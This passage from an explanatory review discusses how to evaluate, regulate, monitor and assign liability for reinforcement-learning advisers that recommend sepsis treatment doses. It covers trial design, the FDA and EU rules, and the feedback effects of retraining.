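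A *micro-randomised trial* addresses that problem by randomising the same person repeatedly. In the first HeartSteps trial, a phone app randomised whether to send each of 44 adults a suggestion to be active, up to five times a day for six weeks, or about 210 times per person. The suggestions increased steps in the next half hour by about 14 per cent on average, though chance could explain a difference of that size, and the effect faded over the weeks.

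Because the app chooses among the options at random with known probabilities, the data have no hidden confounding and contain enough examples of each. A program can learn from the data afterwards or adjust the probabilities while the trial runs.

The method is better suited to measuring short-term effects, such as how many steps someone walks in the next half hour, than outcomes that build up over months. It also can't be used directly in intensive care, because a random choice between 25 dose combinations would include some that no doctor would accept. A milder version could limit the random choice to two options that the doctor considers equally good.

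### Who is harmed when the average improves?

A policy can help on average and still harm a group of patients. If it raises survival by 3 percentage points for four-fifths of patients and lowers it by 8 for the rest, the average gain is 0.8 points, and the policy would look successful in a large trial that reported only the average.

The evidence on vasopressin shows how hard such differences are to establish. The randomised trial VASST compared norepinephrine alone with norepinephrine plus vasopressin in 778 patients and found no benefit overall. But among patients with less severe shock, 35.8 per cent of those given vasopressin had died by 90 days, against 46.1 per cent of those given norepinephrine alone. Kalimouttou and colleagues cite this as support for starting vasopressin earlier. They also report a p-value of 0.10 for the difference between the severity groups, which is weak evidence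 that the drug works differently in the two. If it does, patients with more severe shock gained little or nothing from vasopressin, and the OVISS rule would give it to most of them too.

The OVISS team compared its results by sex, race and age and found no significant differences. This is only slightly reassuring for small groups. About 1,060 of the 10,217 patients in the external records were Black, and an interval based on a tenth of the patients is about three times as wide as one based on all of them. If the odds ratio in this group were also 0.81, its interval would run from roughly 0.58 to 1.14, which would not rule out higher mortality among Black patients. In the Californian records used to train the program, race was "other" or unknown for 45 per cent of patients.

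Harm can also depend on the type of hospital. As a reason for caution, both of Festor's safety papers cite a system that alerted doctors when a patient had acute kidney injury and provided a set of related orders. In a randomised trial at six American hospitals, the alerts made no difference overall, but deaths rose at the hospitals without teaching programmes. The reason for the extra deaths remains unclear, and the overall result alone would not have revealed them.

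Even the types of patients that a program identifies may differ between hospitals. *Leashing heterogeneous sepsis with phenotype-informed decision support modeling* (Yoon and Shah, 2026) discusses a program that sorts sepsis patients into types by the course of their illness and uses reinforcement learning to suggest treatment. The types in Amsterdam differed from those in MIMIC-IV, and Yoon and Shah suggest that each hospital may have to recalibrate them. They also note that the types depend mainly on laboratory values that may not be ready when the doctor has to decide. A hospital that adopted the program unchanged could therefore assign a patient to the wrong type, and a safety check based on those types would miss the harm.

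## What must be shown before such a system may guide care?

A hospital considering a sepsis program needs to know what evidence is enough and in what order to collect it. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) arranges the evidence in six stages. The later stages depend on the earlier ones and can't replace them, so a smooth launch on the ward doesn't make up for a badly chosen reward.

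The ladder is one researcher's proposal. For this narrative review, Zhao followed references from earlier surveys instead of searching the literature systematically, and did not test whether programs that pass every stage are safer.

### Six stages for one sepsis adviser

Imagine an adviser that recommends doses of fluid and vasopressor every four hours. The questions below paraphrase Zhao's, and the last column applies them to this adviser:

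| Stage | Question | Findings that would stop the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the problem make clinical sense? | The reward favours normal blood pressure over survival, or the data count an ordered dose as a dose given |
| Identification | Can the records support the comparison? | Hardly any severely ill patients received the recommended doses, or doctors relied on signs that the database lacks |
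| Estimation | Would patients be expected to do better? | Withholding all drugs scores just as well, or the effective sample size is 25 |
| Stress testing | Does the benefit survive plausible changes? | It disappears in a later year's patients, or with modest hidden confounding |
| Prospective study | Does the adviser help when doctors use it? | Doctors accept dangerous doses, or patients do no better than under ordinary care |
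| Monitoring | Does the benefit last? | Recommended doses shift after the laboratory changes its lactate test, and nobody has the authority to switch the adviser off |

Zhao concludes that if small changes to the reward produce very different policies, the researchers have found a problem with the goal and have not yet found a best policy. This failure is easy to misread as a technical detail, but they would have to return to the first stage and settle the goal with clinicians.

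Stress testing must also go beyond checking predictions at another hospital, because following the system's advice can change patients' conditions. If it recommends less fluid than doctors used to give, more patients will be in states that were rare before. Its predictions may be wrong for those states even if they are accurate for the hospital's current patients.

Zhao proposes that every study publish an *evidence card* naming the highest stage it reached. The card would also list the parts of the reward, the share of decisions without reliable support and the policies that researchers rejected. The OVISS vasopressin rule would be labeled as externally validated on records, which is much harder to mistake for a trial result than a headline about reduced mortality.

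### Silent trials and limited use

In a *silent trial*, the program runs on data from current patients, but nobody treating them sees its advice. This shows whether lactate results and other measurements reach the program in time for each recommendation. Researchers can also count how often the program recommends a hazardous dose and how often its advice differs from the doctor's decision.

A silent trial can't show that the advice helps, because every patient receives ordinary care. Comparing patients whose doctors happened to agree with the program would bring back the confounding that affects studies of old records.

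The next step is limited decision support, in which a few trained doctors on one ward see the system's advice. Researchers should ask each doctor to record a plan before the recommendation appears. Otherwise, they can't tell whether the advice changed anything. A senior doctor could review any large departure from that plan.

DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline that Baptiste Vasey and colleagues published in 2022, covers this early clinical stage. It has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. Researchers who follow it report, among other things, how closely users followed the intended procedure, which errors and harms occurred, and whether the system changed during the study. Following the guideline makes a study easier to judge but doesn't ensure that it was well designed.

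Like the insulin trial of 16 patients, studies at this stage are usually too small to rule out rare but serious harm.

### What a randomised trial should compare

A hospital can use a trial against ordinary care to decide whether to adopt the system. Such a trial doesn't show whether the learned policy caused any benefit, since a program that only reminds doctors to reassess the patient every four hours might work as well. Adding a third group, whose doctors receive reminders and a simple written protocol, would separate the policy's effect from that of the reminders and protocol.

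The choice of patients for a trial also matters, because the adviser can help only those whose treatment it changes. Suppose, as an invented example, that doctors always follow the advice, and that it changes treatment for one patient in five and lowers mortality among them from 20 to 15 per cent. If mortality is 20 per cent in everyone else, overall mortality falls only to 19 per cent, and a trial of all patients would need about 25,000 in each group. If researchers randomise only when the adviser disagrees with the doctor's recorded plan, about 900 in each group would be enough. The smaller trial would miss harm to other patients, for instance if frequent messages distracted their nurses.

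Doctors who see the advice for one patient may also start treating the comparison patients differently. Researchers can avoid this by randomising whole intensive care units, but the trial then needs more patients.

Before the trial starts, an independent board should fix the dates on which it will examine the results. If it checked five times and stopped whenever the difference was significant at the usual 5 per cent level, a system with no effect would appear to help or harm about 14 per cent of the time. Boards therefore usually require much stronger evidence to stop early for benefit. They may accept weaker evidence to stop for harm, because continuing would expose more patients to it. Some events should pause the trial immediately, such as a recommendation that reaches the wrong patient or gives the dose in the wrong units.

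### When advice becomes a medical device in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats software that recommends treatment as a medical device unless it meets four criteria, which Congress set in 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the current guidance on them. To stay outside the definition, the software must:

- not analyse medical images, signals or patterns, such as readings from a continuous glucose monitor
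- work with medical information, such as single laboratory results and clinical guidelines
- support a healthcare professional's judgement without replacing or directing it
- let the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on the software

The imagined adviser would probably fail all four criteria. FDA counts hourly readings of heart rate and blood oxygen as a pattern, so hourly blood pressures would presumably count too. Software that analyses patterns fails the first two criteria, and software that recommends one specific dose fails the third. FDA doesn't intend to enforce its rules when only one option is clinically appropriate, but this exception applies only to software that otherwise meets all the criteria.

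Software that supports critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet the fourth criterion. FDA reasons that the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. It also cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion, which increases under time pressure. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), FDA moved this limit from the third criterion to the fourth but still hasn't defined when a decision is time-critical.

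In FDA's examples, an alarm that detects sepsis from a patient's record is a medical device, but software that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and suggests several intravenous fluids can fall outside the definition if it also explains the basis for its suggestions well enough. A developer might therefore avoid FDA review by redesigning a treatment adviser to produce a daily list of options.

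Explaining the recommendation could still be an obstacle. The FDA describes non-urgent software, trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The FDA still considers it a device because doctors can't see which information it used or which variables most influenced the result. A neural network that ranks fluids by Q-value could be considered a device for the same reason.

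### The European rules

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 has no comparable exemption for advice that a doctor can review. It classifies software that informs treatment decisions by the harm those decisions could cause. Such software is usually in class IIa, but it moves to IIb if a decision could cause serious deterioration and to III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software that advises on vasopressors could therefore fall into class III, the strictest. An independent body must assess products in all three classes before they go on sale.

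The AI Act of 2024 classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device that requires such an independent assessment. The manufacturer must then also manage risks, control the quality of the training data, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee it.

These duties do not apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force from 27 July 2026 according to the National Law Review, postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists separately. The medical device rules continue to apply.

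### Fixed policies and policies that keep learning

A fixed policy gives the same advice for the same patient state until its manufacturer releases a new version. A continuously learning policy changes as new records arrive, so the version in use in December may differ from the one that passed a trial in June.

US law lets manufacturers get permission for some changes in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. Under FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their effects. FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new submission for each one.

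The December 2024 version of the same guidance covers both automatic software updates and updates that people review. In it, FDA asks manufacturers to set the criteria for accepting a change in advance and to use test data that are independent of the training data and generally come from different sites. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, changes that the manufacturer specified at the first assessment don't require a new one.

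Change control plans suit software that reads X-rays better than they suit treatment policies. The maker of X-ray software can test each update on images with known diagnoses. Patient records don't contain the correct vasopressor dose, so the maker of a treatment policy would have to rely on off-policy evaluation, despite its weaknesses. A change control plan could reasonably cover an adjustment for a new lactate test. But an update that recommends different doses is a new treatment policy, and the old version's trial provides little evidence about it.

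### How retraining can reinforce an error

A fixed policy can become outdated through *drift*, a gradual change in patients, treatment or measurements that makes the training records less representative. Once doctors follow the policy's advice, recent records partly reflect its own choices, which complicates retraining on them to correct for drift.

In an invented example, 800 of 1,000 patients are moderately ill and 200 are severely ill, but the database doesn't record which. An early vasopressor raises survival from 80 to 85 per cent in moderate cases and from 50 to 60 per cent in severe ones. Before the program arrives, doctors give the drug to 400 moderate and 180 severe patients. After its release, they follow its advice to withhold the drug from moderate patients but continue to treat the same 180 severe ones:

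| Records | Survival with early vasopressor | Survival without it | Total survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | 448 of 580 (77%) | 330 of 420 (79%) | 778 |
| After release | 108 of 180 (60%) | 650 of 820 (79%) | 758 |

At first, confounding made the drug look harmful by about 1 percentage point. The advice then led to 20 additional deaths, but in the new records the drug looks worse by 19 points. A program retrained on them would recommend against the drug more strongly. If doctors had followed the advice for everyone, the new records would contain no treated patients.

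Researchers can limit this feedback by storing each recommendation, the doctor's earlier plan and the dose the patient received. They can also keep the program out of some units, or randomise some treatment choices where doctors accept either option. If a high-risk system continues to learn, the AI Act requires its maker to reduce the risk of biased outputs influencing later inputs, but lets the maker choose the method.

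### What to monitor and when to withdraw the program

Zhao recommends monitoring the distribution of recommended treatments, patient outcomes in different groups, uncertainty, overrides and data quality. For the sepsis adviser, a hospital could agree on responses like these before release:

| What staff monitor | Possible problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or late measurements | A data feed has failed | Withhold advice for affected patients |
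| How often the adviser recommends each dose | Patients or measurements have changed | Compare with the silent trial and investigate |
| Overrides | More may mean worse advice; fewer may mean less checking | Review a sample of both accepted and refused advice |
| Hazardous recommendations | The policy or its limits have failed | Suspend the adviser if one reaches a patient |
| Deaths and organ failure, by patient group | The adviser may be harming some patients | Ask independent reviewers, and return to ordinary care if harm seems likely |

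A hospital that monitors only mortality would detect harm very late. Reliably detecting a rise from 20 to 22 per cent would again take about 6,500 patients from before the program's release and 6,500 from after it. A hospital that treats 1,000 sepsis patients a year would need six and a half years to collect the second group, and about 130 additional patients would have died in that time. Hospitals therefore can't wait for proof of excess deaths before withdrawing a program.

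Withdrawing the system also needs preparation. Restoring the previous version helps only if that version still works with current data, and returning to ordinary care requires doctors who are still used to choosing doses themselves.

### How much trial evidence should come first?

Researchers, regulators and industry disagree about how much of this evidence should come before release. Zhao argues that more evidence should be required the faster an action takes effect and the harder it is to reverse. In *Corticosteroids in septic shock*, Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that no reinforcement-learning policy for steroid treatment has proved clinically useful in a prospective study, and they call for trials before individualised advice guides care.

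The FDA has raised the possibility of relying more on monitoring after release, but only for devices that use generative AI. In an August discussion paper, described in Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency asks whether to accept more uncertainty about such devices' benefits and risks before they reach the market. The discussion paper sets no policy, and a program that only picks doses from a list would not normally count as generative AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents device manufacturers among other businesses, warns in its reply, *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), that rules that are too strict or too loose could delay patients' access to useful tools.

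The evidence favours testing a vasopressor adviser in a randomised trial before general use. Doctors can refuse bad advice, but in the simulated ward, unsafe recommendations shifted their doses by as large a share as safe ones did. Mortality monitoring would also take years to reveal a moderate increase in deaths. The drawback is that a large trial takes years too, during which patients go without a useful program, and the software may be obsolete by the end. The case for requiring a trial first is weaker for a daily list of fluid options, which gives doctors more time to notice a mistake.

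### Who answers for harm?

If a patient dies after a doctor follows a program's bad advice, the doctor, the hospital and the manufacturer may all face claims. One view is that the doctor should answer for the decision, because the program only advises and the doctor could have refused. The objection is that a doctor with a few minutes to act may have no practical way to check the advice. The FDA makes the same point when it classifies time-critical software as a device, although that classification doesn't decide who is liable.

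If only doctors were held responsible, manufacturers would have less reason to prevent errors that doctors can't see. Hospitals would likewise have less reason to check that a program suits their patients, train staff or respond to warnings if responsibility fell only on manufacturers.

The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 places part of the responsibility on manufacturers. It treats software as a product and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Manufacturers can be liable for defects that arise from later updates or continued learning under their control. The injured person normally has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove negligence.

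Causation is hard to prove in sepsis because many patients die even with good care. If bad advice raises the risk of death from 20 to 25 per cent, four out of five patients who die after receiving it would have died anyway, and nobody can tell which deaths the advice caused. A court would at least need to know which version of the program was running, what data it had, what it recommended and what the doctor had planned. Zhao's evidence card would also list who approved the program and who must respond when something goes wrong.
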